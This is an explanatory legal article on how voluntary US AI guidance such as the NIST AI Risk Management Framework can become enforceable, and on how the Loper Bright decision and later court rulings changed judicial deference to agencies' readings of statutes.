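# How nonbinding AI guidance becomes enforceable in the United States after Loper Bright

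## What is nonbinding AI guidance, and what would make it enforceable?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) is a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency that sets standards but does not regulate, published it in January 2023. No federal law requires companies in general to use it, and NIST cannot punish a company that ignores it. Most of what the federal government has issued on AI also consists of guidance, frameworks, technical standards and agreements with companies, none of which creates a general legal duty on its own. These texts can still matter in court, because legislatures, customers, judges and the companies themselves can attach consequences to them.

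### The NIST AI RMF

Congress ordered the framework in the U.S. Code section on AI standards, enacted on 1 January 2021, which gave NIST two years to work on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Because Congress chose the word "voluntary", NIST was not free to drop it. According to NIST's announcement of the release, the drafting took 18 months and drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

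The core of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) consists of four functions. "Govern" concerns the organisation's own policies, training and division of responsibility. "Map" means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing the system for those harms, before release and regularly afterwards. "Manage" means deciding which risks to deal with first and assigning money and staff to them. NIST splits each function into categories and subcategories, and "govern" alone has 19 subcategories. Some are quite concrete. For instance, an organisation should have a way to inventory its AI systems, and its executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

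The subcategories would make awkward rules, though they can look like rules at first. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and users may pick the subcategories that suit them. NIST also doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear. Two developers could map and measure the same danger, make opposite decisions about releasing the model, and both truthfully say that they followed the framework. Anyone who wants to enforce the framework must first define what counts as following it.

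NIST is also changing the text of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, whose web page carried a notice in 2026 that version 1.0 "is being revised". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST notes in its online edition. One of the six "govern" categories covers workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so the revision could change the framework's core as well as its preamble. A contract or statute that names "the NIST AI RMF" without a version number may then refer to a different document from the one its drafters read.

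Even federal agencies have no general statutory duty to use the framework. Representative Ted Lieu proposed such a duty in a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

### The kinds of instrument

Lawyers sort official texts by the power behind them and the procedure that produced them. Seven kinds come up repeatedly in AI policy.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Procedure | Whom it binds |
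|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative rule | An agency, under power from Congress | Public notice, comments, final rule with reasons | The public and the agency |
| Interpretive rule | An agency that administers a statute | No notice or comment needed | Nobody outside the government |
| Policy statement | An agency with discretion to use | No notice or comment needed | Nobody outside the government; sometimes the agency's own staff |
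| Executive order | The President | Signature and publication | Mainly federal officials and agencies |
| Technical standard | Usually a private standards body, often with NIST taking part | Consensus among the participants | Nobody, until a law or contract names it |
| Voluntary framework | An agency or a private body | Whatever consultation the issuer chooses, unless a statute requires more | Nobody |
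| Company pledge | A company, alone or with others | None | Nobody automatically, though other law may hold the company to its word |

Agencies make legislative rules through "notice and comment", a procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The U.S. Code's *Rule making* (2023) section requires the agency to first publish a notice that states the legal authority it relies on and the substance of the proposed rule. The agency then takes comments from interested people, and it must consider and answer the significant ones. Finally, it publishes the rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

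Consultation alone does not make a rule. NIST asked the public about its AI framework more than once and got hundreds of replies, but Congress had given it no power to require anyone to follow the framework.

Interpretive rules and policy statements, the two main kinds of guidance document, are exempt from notice and comment. Anything relating to government contracts, grants or benefits is also exempt, so the APA does not require notice and comment before an agency changes what it demands of its suppliers.

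The U.S. Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015) shows how much freedom the exemption from notice and comment gives agencies, and the limits of what they can issue under it. The Labor Department advised in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers did not fall under an exemption from overtime pay. In 2006, after new regulations, it advised that they did, and in 2010 it switched back. It did not ask for comments on any of these interpretations. A trade association sued, arguing that an agency could not reverse a settled interpretation of its own regulation without notice and comment. The Court disagreed, reasoning that an agency that needs no comment period to issue an interpretation needs none to change it. But it added that interpretive rules lack the force of law. Likewise, an agency can quickly issue or withdraw an interpretation of how an old statute applies to AI, but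 that interpretation is not legally binding.

A policy statement describes an agency's plans, which might include the kinds of AI product it intends to investigate first, while an interpretive rule addresses the meaning of the law.

Executive orders carry more weight than either within the government, but they usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. They can also be short-lived, because a later President can generally revoke them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its introduction to the subject. President Biden's main AI order, from 2023, has already been revoked. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, deals with the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. It encourages but does not require developers to give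 the government access to models before release. It also expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) emphasizes.

Some arrangements don't fit into a single row of the table. For example, NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were more formal than a pledge, but they did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

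### Four tests of enforceability

Whether a text is enforceable depends on who can bring a case, before whom, for what remedy, and what that person must prove. The answers are usually easy to find for a legislative rule. The agency can typically bring a case before a court or its own tribunal, seek a penalty that Congress has authorised, and must mainly prove that the company broke the rule. Nobody can bring a case based on the NIST AI RMF alone.

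The last test separates binding texts from merely influential ones. In 2017, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that an agency not treat a policy statement as a standard whose breach is "an independent basis for action" against a member of the public. A document is therefore binding if an agency can win by proving only that a company departed from it. If the agency has to prove that the company broke a statute, and uses the document only to help show this, the document is closer to evidence. Much of the dispute over AI guidance is about which of these two ways an agency is actually using a document.

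### Five routes to legal force

Companies say they use NIST's work. On the day it released the framework, NIST published statements from organisations that had already committed to use or promote it. A witness later told a House Oversight Committee hearing that NIST's guidelines contain "a lot of recommendations that we actually follow", News From The States reported.

Suppose a developer called Alder sells a general-purpose language model and says on its website, "We follow the NIST AI RMF." Alder keeps no inventory of its AI systems and has never written down how much risk it will accept, though NIST lists both among the framework's subcategories. The statement's legal consequences for Alder depend on who acts on it.

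A regulator can give a text force through agency practice, when officials who already have power over a company use the text to decide what to approve or whom to investigate. If Alder needs a permit for a medical version of its model, and the reviewers see following the framework as a sign of a careful applicant, then following it is the easiest way to get the permit. ACUS lists this need for prior approval among the reasons firms obey guidance they could lawfully ignore. But if the regulator refuses the permit or takes Alder to court, it has to justify its action under the statute it administers. Alder's sentence may earn it some goodwill or prompt awkward questions, but it doesn't change the company's legal duties.

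A legislature can go further and write the framework into a statute, as some states have done. If the statute makes following the framework a duty, an enforcer such as the state attorney general can sue Alder for a civil penalty by proving that it fell short. If the statute makes compliance an affirmative defence, meaning a ground that defeats or reduces liability, Alder can raise the framework in court but has to prove that it complied. Its website will not be enough to prove this, and it has few of the records it will need.

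A contract can make guidance enforceable without a legislature. A hospital that buys Alder's model can copy the sentence into the agreement. If Alder then breaches it, the hospital can sue, usually for damages, without showing that anyone at Alder was careless. The legal risk is greater when the customer is the federal government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim of compliance to get paid may face a suit under the False Claims Act, which also lets private whistleblowers sue.

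Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, works differently because the person suing may never have dealt with Alder. Someone injured by the model sues for negligence, usually seeking damages, and must prove that Alder failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The injured person can cite the framework as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. Alder's sentence matters little here, since the framework could be cited even if Alder had never mentioned it, though the sentence does make it hard for Alder to plead ignorance. Andrew Burt, a lawyer who co-founded the firm BNH.ai, expected something like this in 2023. He told the news site Datanami, in an interview carried by AIwire (2023), that one advantage of the framework was that it was voluntary, and added, "I think it's going to set the standard". It is uncertain whether judges will agree.

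Finally, the company's own promise can be enough to support a case. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business claims, and so can state attorneys general under their own laws. The Commission would have to show that Alder's sentence was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, but not that the model hurt anybody. The usual remedy is an order to stop, and sometimes the company must also pay money. This is the only route Alder could have avoided by making no promise, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise little.

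The missing inventory matters differently under each route. If the hospital's contract specifically requires an inventory, the breach is clear. If the contract just repeats the website, Alder will answer that NIST lets users choose among subcategories and that it chose others. The injured person has to link the missing inventory to the injury, which may be impossible. The Commission would ask what an ordinary buyer takes "follow" to mean. The vaguer the guidance, the more enforcement depends on the statute, contract or promise around it.

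### Why guidance dominates federal AI policy

Speed is the usual explanation for why agencies issue nonbinding AI guidance, and it is partly right. ACUS observes that policy statements often take less time and fewer resources than legislative rules and are generally better suited to uncertainty, which is high in AI. But speed doesn't explain the NIST AI RMF, which took a year and a half and went through two public drafts.

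The lack of legislation helps explain why federal AI guidance is nonbinding. When FedScoop's *Chevron's downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws* appeared in July 2024, Congress had passed no major AI package and federal agencies were working largely from the President's instructions. Two years later, the Congressional Research Service still described mandatory pre-release testing of models as something found in proposed bills. An agency needs authority from Congress to make a legislative rule, but needs little or none to publish advice. In the AI section of the U.S. Code, Congress gave NIST tasks such as supporting research, developing best practices and taking part in standard-setting, none of which involves giving orders to a company.

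Politics also plays a part. Executive Order 14409 disclaims a licensing regime because the President did not want one, so better statutes alone would not have produced it.

Guidance also gives opponents less to challenge in court. Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor at Berkeley, told FedScoop that most of President Biden's 2023 order would survive the end of Chevron deference, the rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Most of the order was nonbinding work, such as reports and guidelines, to which Chevron had never applied. Experts singled out a binding part as open to challenge. It used the Defense Production Act, a national-security statute, to make developers disclose information about powerful models. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures thought a challenge possible, but Matt Mittlesteadt of the Mercatus Center thought one could easily argue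 that the President had the authority. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright ended Chevron deference, an agency that wants to require something of AI developers, rather than recommend it, has to convince courts that it has the authority without relying on deference to its own reading of the statute.

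## What did Loper Bright change, and what did it leave alone?

From 1984 to 2024, courts reviewed an agency's reading of a statute using the two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. That case concerned whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as one "stationary source" under the Clean Air Act. At step one, the court asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the court applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any "permissible" reading the agency offered at step two, even if the judges would have read the words differently.

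Chevron's second step changed the result only when judges preferred another reading of the statute but found the agency's reasonable. *After Chevron* (2024), by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, points out that this was a relatively narrow class of cases. The step was still valuable to agencies, partly because a new administration could replace one permissible reading with another, and courts had to accept the new one too.

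### The holding

Loper Bright, the case that ended Chevron deference, was about who pays for observers on herring boats. Federal law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require fishing boats to carry observers, who collect data on the fishery. The statute names three groups that must pay for their observers, and Atlantic herring boats are not among them. In 2020 the Service nevertheless issued a rule requiring some herring boats to pay for theirs, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. A federal appeals court found the statute not wholly clear on this point and deferred to the Service.

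In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron*. They relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section sets lenient standards for reviewing policy choices and findings of fact. For example, a court may set aside a policy choice only if it is arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Because the section sets no lenient standard for questions of law, Chief Justice John Roberts inferred that Congress meant judges to answer those themselves. On this view, even an ambiguous statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find with the ordinary tools of interpretation. Roberts wrote that if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible", so a court must reject an agency's reading that is reasonable but not the best.

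Chevron's defenders had treated ambiguity in a statute as a sign that Congress wanted the agency to fill the gap. The Supreme Court called this a fiction, because legislators often leave words unclear by accident or fail to foresee a question. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that judges would now make technical decisions that Congress would rather leave to experts. The majority replied that courts decide technical questions all the time, with help from the parties and the agency. Kagan had raised AI in particular at the oral argument in January 2024, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024).

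The justices sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the herring boats had to pay, so the decision contains no worked example of how to find a statute's best reading.

### Small electric motors under both regimes

Bullock takes an example from *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), decided by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for certain "small electric motors". Under the statute's definition, the motor had to be a "NEMA general purpose" motor of a certain type and, in a phrase that followed a comma, "built in a two-digit frame number series in accordance with" a 1987 industry standard written by NEMA, the manufacturers' trade association. In 2010 the department set standards for motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. NEMA sued, arguing that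 its own tables listed no small motor above 1 horsepower.

At Chevron's first step, the Fourth Circuit majority decided that the definition did not unambiguously incorporate NEMA's horsepower limit. The reference to the 1987 publication came after the comma, so it could apply to frame size alone, and frame size concerns a motor's physical dimensions rather than its power. Elsewhere in the same statute, Congress had written an explicit horsepower range for larger motors. At the second step, the department's reading only had to be reasonable. The department had checked manufacturers' catalogues and found that they sold motors of up to 3 horsepower, in two-digit frames, as general purpose. The majority found the reading reasonable but expressly declined to rule that it was the only permissible one.

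Under Loper Bright, the court would have to decide which reading was best. Judge Dennis Shedd's dissent shows how NEMA might have won. Shedd read the whole definition as incorporating NEMA's standard, including its limit, and cited a House committee report that described the provision as covering motors "of less than one horsepower". He thought the catalogues didn't matter because Congress had adopted the standard as it stood in 1992. That argument fits well with Loper Bright, where the Supreme Court wrote that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it.

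Bullock predicted that suits like NEMA's would probably succeed more often without Chevron. The department might still have won this one, since the majority thought the text and grammar strongly supported its reading. But it could no longer win before a judge who thought NEMA's reading was slightly better.

The Fourth Circuit also noted that deference was "particularly great" for highly technical questions in fast-changing fields, and AI would have been an obvious candidate for it. This is partly why Bullock thinks AI governance may lose more from the end of Chevron than other areas of regulation.

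### What survived

Judges may still give weight to an agency's views. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), employees sought pay for time they had spent waiting, and the official in charge of the federal wage law had published views on waiting time. The Supreme Court held that these views did not bind judges but could guide them, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. Their weight depended on how thoroughly the agency had considered the question, how valid its reasoning was, how consistent it had been, and anything else that gave its view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

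In Loper Bright the Supreme Court kept Skidmore. It added that an agency's reading of a statute may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was enacted and has kept it since, and especially informative if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Bullock calls this "not really deference at all", because the agency's view counts only so far as it persuades the judge. Within a year, appeals courts had started to differ on how much weight to give agencies' views, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025).

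Congress can also hand a choice to an agency, in which case the best reading of the statute is that the agency decides. The Supreme Court described three kinds of wording that can do this:

- **Power to define a term.** One statute requires companies to report defects at nuclear facilities that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". This is express delegation in its plainest form.
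- **Power to fill in the details.** Congress sets up a scheme and tells the agency to make rules that complete it.
- **Flexible words.** Terms such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" leave room for judgment. The EPA, for example, must regulate certain power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary".

In such cases, the court still checks that the delegation is constitutional, determines its limits, and reviews whether the agency reasoned properly within them. If Congress had let the Energy Department define "small electric motor" as it saw fit, NEMA's argument about the scope of its 1987 standard would have been much weaker. Bullock suggests that a law could likewise let the Commerce Department define "frontier model".

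It is unclear how readily judges will find such delegations. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), by the Stanford law professor Mila Sohoni, notes that none of the statutes the Court cited uses "magic words", so Congress need not announce that it is delegating. The legal scholar Thomas Merrill, whom Sohoni draws on, thinks a broad view of delegation would restore much of the discretion that agencies lost when the Court overruled Chevron, while a narrow view would leave them little. For the largest decisions, agencies also face the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress.

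Court decisions made under Chevron also stand. The Supreme Court wrote that earlier holdings that "specific agency actions are lawful" remain precedents, and that reliance on Chevron is not enough reason to overrule them. The small-motors rule is therefore safer than a new rule with the same reasoning. Sohoni finds this odd, because a court that called an agency's reading reasonable had not held that the reading was the statute's meaning. Older rules that no court has upheld are easier to challenge. Three days after Loper Bright, as Bamberger and colleagues note, the Supreme Court ruled that the time limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule injures the challenger, so a company founded this year could in principle challenge a rule from decades ago.

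Loper Bright also left in place Section 706's lenient standards for reviewing an agency's factual findings and policy choices. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what an environmental review should cover. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites the case as an example of the Court's continued deference. Jack Beermann, writing for the Cato Institute, expects that many disputes the government might once have argued under Chevron will now fall under these lenient standards. In AI disputes, whether a statute covers language models is a question of law, but whether a particular model can find software vulnerabilities is a question of fact, on which an agency that has tested the model starts with an advantage.

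Courts still defer to some guidance under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). They accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own regulation if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is an official, considered position that draws on the agency's expertise. An agency with a binding rule on AI in medical devices could therefore clarify an unclear term through guidance and expect more than Skidmore respect. *Kisor* doesn't apply if the agency has no such rule to interpret.

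Kisor deference may not last. Bamberger and colleagues note that only five justices voted to keep the doctrine, out of respect for precedent, and that Roberts, who cast the deciding vote, declined to call it lawful or wise. In January 2026 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, described such doctrines as still on the books, "albeit perhaps on life support".

### Why guidance lost less than rules

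Most guidance did not qualify for Chevron deference even before Loper Bright ended it. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the Labor Department had advised a county by letter that it could not make employees use up their saved time off unless they had agreed beforehand. The Supreme Court gave the letter only Skidmore respect, because opinion letters, policy statements, agency manuals and enforcement guidelines lack the force of law. The Court found the letter unpersuasive and ruled for the county.

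A year later, *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001) applied similar reasoning to a customs ruling that classified day planners as bound diaries, and so subject to a tariff. The Supreme Court later said in *Loper Bright* that *Mead* had largely limited *Chevron* deference to interpretations issued through notice and comment or formal adjudication, a trial-like procedure inside an agency. Some less formal interpretations still qualified, but agencies could not count on it.

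| What the court reviews | Before Loper Bright | After Loper Bright |
|---|---|---|
| A legislative rule that rests on an ambiguous statute | Chevron deference | The court's own best reading, with Skidmore respect |
| A legislative rule within an express delegation | Limits of the delegation and quality of the reasoning | The same |
| Guidance on what a statute means | Usually Skidmore respect | Skidmore respect |
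| Guidance on what the agency's own regulation means | Kisor deference, if the conditions are met | The same, for now |
| Findings of fact and policy choices | Lenient review | The same |

Loper Bright therefore weakened binding rules more than guidance. Judges used to have to accept an agency's reading of a statute if it was reasonable and the agency had adopted it through notice and comment. Now the agency has to persuade them that its reading is right, much as it would if the reading appeared in a letter or memo.

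However, the gap has narrowed only in how courts treat the agency's interpretation. Suppose an agency decides that an old product-safety statute covers Alder, the developer that promised to follow the NIST AI RMF, and wants Alder to test its model in a particular way. Before 2024, if the statute was ambiguous, Alder would have had to show that a legislative rule's reading of it was unreasonable. Now Alder only has to offer a better reading, whether the agency has issued a rule or guidance. If Alder loses that argument, a valid rule obliges it to run the tests, but if the agency has only issued guidance, the agency still has to prove that the statute itself requires them.

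### Will agencies prefer guidance?

Agencies now have less reason to spend years on a rule, because notice and comment takes as much work as before but courts defer less to the result. Guidance is quicker to issue and, after Perez, easy to revise. That flexibility could be useful if appeals courts in different regions adopt different best readings of the same statute.

However, besides giving up Chevron deference, an agency that relies on guidance cannot create new duties and may be unable to use its strongest powers. The nuclear statute, for instance, lets the Commission define a safety hazard "by regulations", so a memo would not be enough. In interviews described on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, several people who draft rules for agencies said that finding a specific delegation had become more important than relying on a general power to make rules.

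Under Skidmore, courts also give more weight to an agency's interpretation when the agency has considered it carefully, and notice and comment is a good way to show that care. The law firm Porter Wright (2025) reports that agencies now answer even marginal comments in detail, hoping to earn respect for their thoroughness. Its example is the US Patent and Trademark Office, which published a 266-page proposal to justify changes to its fees. This shows what agencies believe will work, but not that judges give a 266-page explanation more weight than a good 20-page one. An agency could also show care by inviting comments on guidance.

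Agencies can easily change guidance, which can also count against it in court. Courts applying Skidmore favour longstanding positions over novel ones, so Ascher, Dobbs-Allsopp and Klarman, in *Guidance for the Post-Chevron World*, advise policymakers to connect new rules to past practice. The Labor Department could have shown little consistency after the reversals at issue in Perez. Such reversals may become more common because, as Caputo describes, the Supreme Court in June 2026 ended the long-standing rule that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. A new President can now change those agencies' positions more easily.

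Counting rules and guidance documents would not easily settle who is right, because a fall in rulemaking could come from Loper Bright or from several orders President Trump issued in 2025 to cut regulations and the federal workforce. Anuj Desai, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, notes in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* (2025) that these orders are likely to constrain agencies significantly, apart from any effect of Loper Bright.

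An agency's choice between guidance and a rule probably depends on whether it expects a court challenge. Guidance has become relatively more attractive where companies want the agency's goodwill and will mostly follow its advice, as Alder might when seeking a permit. A rule is still better against a company that is ready to go to court, especially if Congress has let the agency define the key terms.

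### A large shift or a statement of principle?

Legal scholars disagree about how much power Loper Bright moved from agencies to courts. Desai quotes Rachel Barkow, who called the decision "nothing short of a revolution" in the division of authority between judges and agency officials, and Laurence Tribe, who wrote that it "essentially deconstructed the administrative state". Judge Patrick Bumatay of the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, called it a "sea change" in a dissent quoted by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. But he was complaining that a panel of his own court had brought Chevron back under the name of Skidmore, which suggests that judges who want to defer to agencies can still do so.

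Desai thinks that Loper Bright is mainly "an expressive act", by which the Supreme Court declared that judges have the final word on what the law means. Desai notes that Roberts argued from general principles and did not name a single agency reading that Chevron had wrongly protected. The opinion also left room for delegation and Skidmore respect, so courts can consider the same concerns as before under those headings. Desai adds that agencies still know more than judges about technical subjects, and that neither courts nor litigants have the capacity to contest everything agencies do. Many disputes also mix law with fact, and the Court did not explain where interpretation ends.

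The practical reasons are more convincing than the textual ones. An opinion's tone may show what the justices intended, but lower-court judges can use its wording for other ends. Sohoni compares the decision to the rope in a tug of war between supporters and opponents of agency power. Sohoni also quotes Cass Sunstein's guess that a rise of 3 or 4 percent in the rate at which courts strike down agency action would be surprisingly small and a rise of 30 or 40 percent shockingly large, a range wide enough to fit both camps' views.

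Even if Desai is right about federal regulation as a whole, AI could be an exception. As Bullock argues, statutes have many gaps when agencies apply them to technology that came later, and Chevron let agencies fill those gaps. An agency that now applies a decades-old statute to frontier models has no interpretation from the time of enactment to cite, and no long record of applying the statute to such systems. It has to rely on its reasoning and technical knowledge, and neither will help much if the judge reads the statute differently.

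## How have agencies' readings fared in court since 2024?

Since Loper Bright, agencies have won somewhat more than half of their disputes over what a statute means. They have done much worse when defending new rules, and much better when a court decided that Congress had left the choice to them. Loper Bright's effect on these results is less clear.

### Ninety-one decisions

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 decisions from the first 14 months after Loper Bright. Courts agreed with the agency's reading of the statute in 52 of them. That count includes any decisions that accepted the agency's reading but struck down the rule for another reason. Goodwin and Holm work with the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports stronger regulation.

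| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision under Chevron controlled | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous text | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

(Goodwin and Holm print 19 percent for the unambiguous cases, but 4 of 19 is 21 percent.)

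Goodwin and Holm conclude from these figures that agencies should argue that the key words are ambiguous, and that their opponents should argue that the words are clear. This advice may reverse cause and effect. A judge who thinks an agency is plainly wrong will probably call the text clear, and a judge who finds that Congress gave the agency discretion has already decided most of the case in its favour. The labels are also debatable. Goodwin and Holm note that courts could have treated "crime of child abuse" as leaving room for agency judgment, but did not.

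### Has the win rate fallen?

The usual baseline is Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), which covers 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 77.4 percent of the time when the court applied Chevron deference and 56 percent when it used Skidmore. The new figure of 57 percent is close to the old Skidmore rate, as one might expect if Loper Bright simply moved cases from Chevron to Skidmore.

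However, 77.4 percent is too high a baseline, because it leaves out cases in which courts cited Chevron and then did not apply it. Agencies won on 71 percent of all the interpretations in the study. That still implies a drop of 14 points, but Goodwin and Holm don't explain how they found their 91 cases. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

Lindsay Clayton, who helps run the Justice Department's tax litigation, told a conference in January 2026 that agencies' win rates had held steady at around 60 percent, according to Shaw, in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg ‘Tsunami’*. The department defends agencies in court, but a much longer data series gives some support to Clayton's claim. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, used language models to classify outcomes from a collection of about 500,000 published federal decisions going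 back to 1875, and found that appeals courts accepted agencies' readings about 60 percent of the time both before Chevron and under it. *FDA After Loper Bright* likewise concludes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally won disputes over its statute in the decade before Chevron, and often lost at Chevron's first step afterwards.

In the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), Ryan Mulvey accepts that agencies' win rate has fallen and welcomes it. He argues that Chevron tempted agencies to stretch their statutes, so more defeats are a sign that judges are doing their job. He also writes, incorrectly, that agencies still win more than half the time when the statute is unambiguous; they won 4 of 19 such cases. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* (October 2026) describes the same development as a massive transfer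 of power from the elected branches to judges. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the change is good.

Agencies' success rates also differ widely by type of action, which an average does not show. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) reviewed decisions from the first six months after the ruling. In direct challenges to new rules, courts blocked the rule or sent it back to the agency in 31 of 37 decisions (83.8 percent). But they upheld agency orders, such as permits and enforcement decisions, in 54 of 76 cases (71 percent). Craig suggests that orders mostly carry out a statute day to day, while rules are more likely to take it in a new direction.

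The 37 decisions concern fewer than 37 rules because several courts sometimes reviewed the same rule. Craig also thinks many of these rules were vulnerable anyway. Even so, a new rule on AI would belong to the group that has fared worst in court.

### Why win rates mislead

Agencies consider how judges will rule when they choose how to read a statute. Stiglitz models this choice by placing readings on a scale of boldness from 0 to 1. Each judge accepts readings up to some point on the scale, and the agency gains more from a bolder reading, but only if it wins. If judges' limits are evenly spread across the scale, a reading at point *x* wins with probability 1 − *x*. The agency therefore maximises *x*(1 − *x*) by choosing 0.5, and it wins half its cases.

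Suppose deference makes every judge accept readings that are 0.2 bolder. The agency maximises *x*(1.2 − *x*), so it picks 0.6 and wins 60 percent of the time. It uses half of the extra room for a bolder reading and half for better odds. If the Supreme Court then ends deference, rules already written at 0.6 win only 40 percent of the time, while later rules, written at 0.5, win 50 percent. Early studies of Loper Bright mostly cover readings that agencies adopted under Chevron, so they may overstate the decision's lasting effect on agencies' win rates.

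Some agencies have already adapted. Shamik Trivedi of the Treasury told the same January conference that the department's new tax rules begin by stating where it thinks its authority comes from.

Win rates also cover only the disputes that reach a judgment. If companies mostly avoid challenging the rules most likely to survive, the cases that judges see are unusually hard for agencies to win. A study described on Notice & Comment found challenges to only 397 of 1,870 major rules issued over roughly 24 years from 1996. This problem would be smaller if most important federal rules ended up in court, as Stiglitz assumes.

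The government can also abandon a case, even one it has won. According to *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, the Trump administration stopped defending several Biden-era health rules, so no appeals court ruled on them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* records that in June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out a ruling in favour of the Energy Department's efficiency standards after the government's lawyers confessed error.

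Finally, researchers count agency wins differently. Jacobi and Mickel (2025), in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, report a success rate of over 73 percent, because courts gave weight to the agency's reading and upheld it in 22 of the 30 decisions they studied that discussed Skidmore. Goodwin and Holm found only 8 agency wins in 15 cases that used Skidmore's factors. Part of the gap comes from what counts as a loss. Jacobi and Mickel put *Shamrock Building Materials v. United States* among their eight failures because the court declined to apply Skidmore, but Craig lists the same case as a government victory.

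Stiglitz found no consistent link between deference and agencies' success, and suggests that busy judges tend to go along with agencies in routine cases, whatever doctrine applies. This explanation is plausible, but a dispute over whether an old statute covers frontier AI would not be routine.

### The split over Skidmore

Appeals courts disagree about whether an agency's view deserves any weight beyond the strength of its arguments. *Against Deferential Skidmore* (McGinnis and Pillari 2026) distinguishes an "educational" version of Skidmore, in which the agency informs the judge as an expert witness might, from a "deferential" version, in which the agency's status adds weight to its view. McGinnis and Pillari think only the educational version is lawful, because an agency with real expertise can explain what it knows.

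The Ninth Circuit has gone furthest towards deference. Christian Lopez, a Mexican citizen, faced deportation after four convictions for petty theft, which the government called crimes of "moral turpitude". The Board of Immigration Appeals had changed its view of which thefts qualify. In 2024 a Ninth Circuit panel accepted the new view as thorough and well reasoned, and dropped the court's contrary precedent. The full court declined to rehear the case in *Lopez v. Bondi* (2025). Judge Bumatay, dissenting, objected that the panel had started by asking whether the board's view deserved respect, when it should have asked which reading was best.

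The Fourth Circuit followed the panel in April 2025 in a case about the same immigration rule, Bloomberg Law reported. The Fifth Circuit was sceptical of deference in *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), reasoning that an agency's reading doesn't need deference if it is the best one and doesn't deserve it otherwise. But the court still upheld the Labor Department's rule on overtime pay.

The Fifth Circuit's argument works only once the judge knows which reading is best. A judge who is still unsure can reasonably treat the agency's experience as evidence. That supports the educational version but doesn't justify giving the agency's reading extra weight because of its status.

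So far the split seems to have changed few outcomes. In Goodwin and Holm's 49 best-reading cases, agencies won 53 percent of those in which the court used Skidmore's factors and 56 percent of the rest. Mulvey says most courts have not followed the Ninth Circuit. But that circuit covers California, where several frontier developers are headquartered, so a carefully reasoned agency memo about AI might carry more weight there than in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit.

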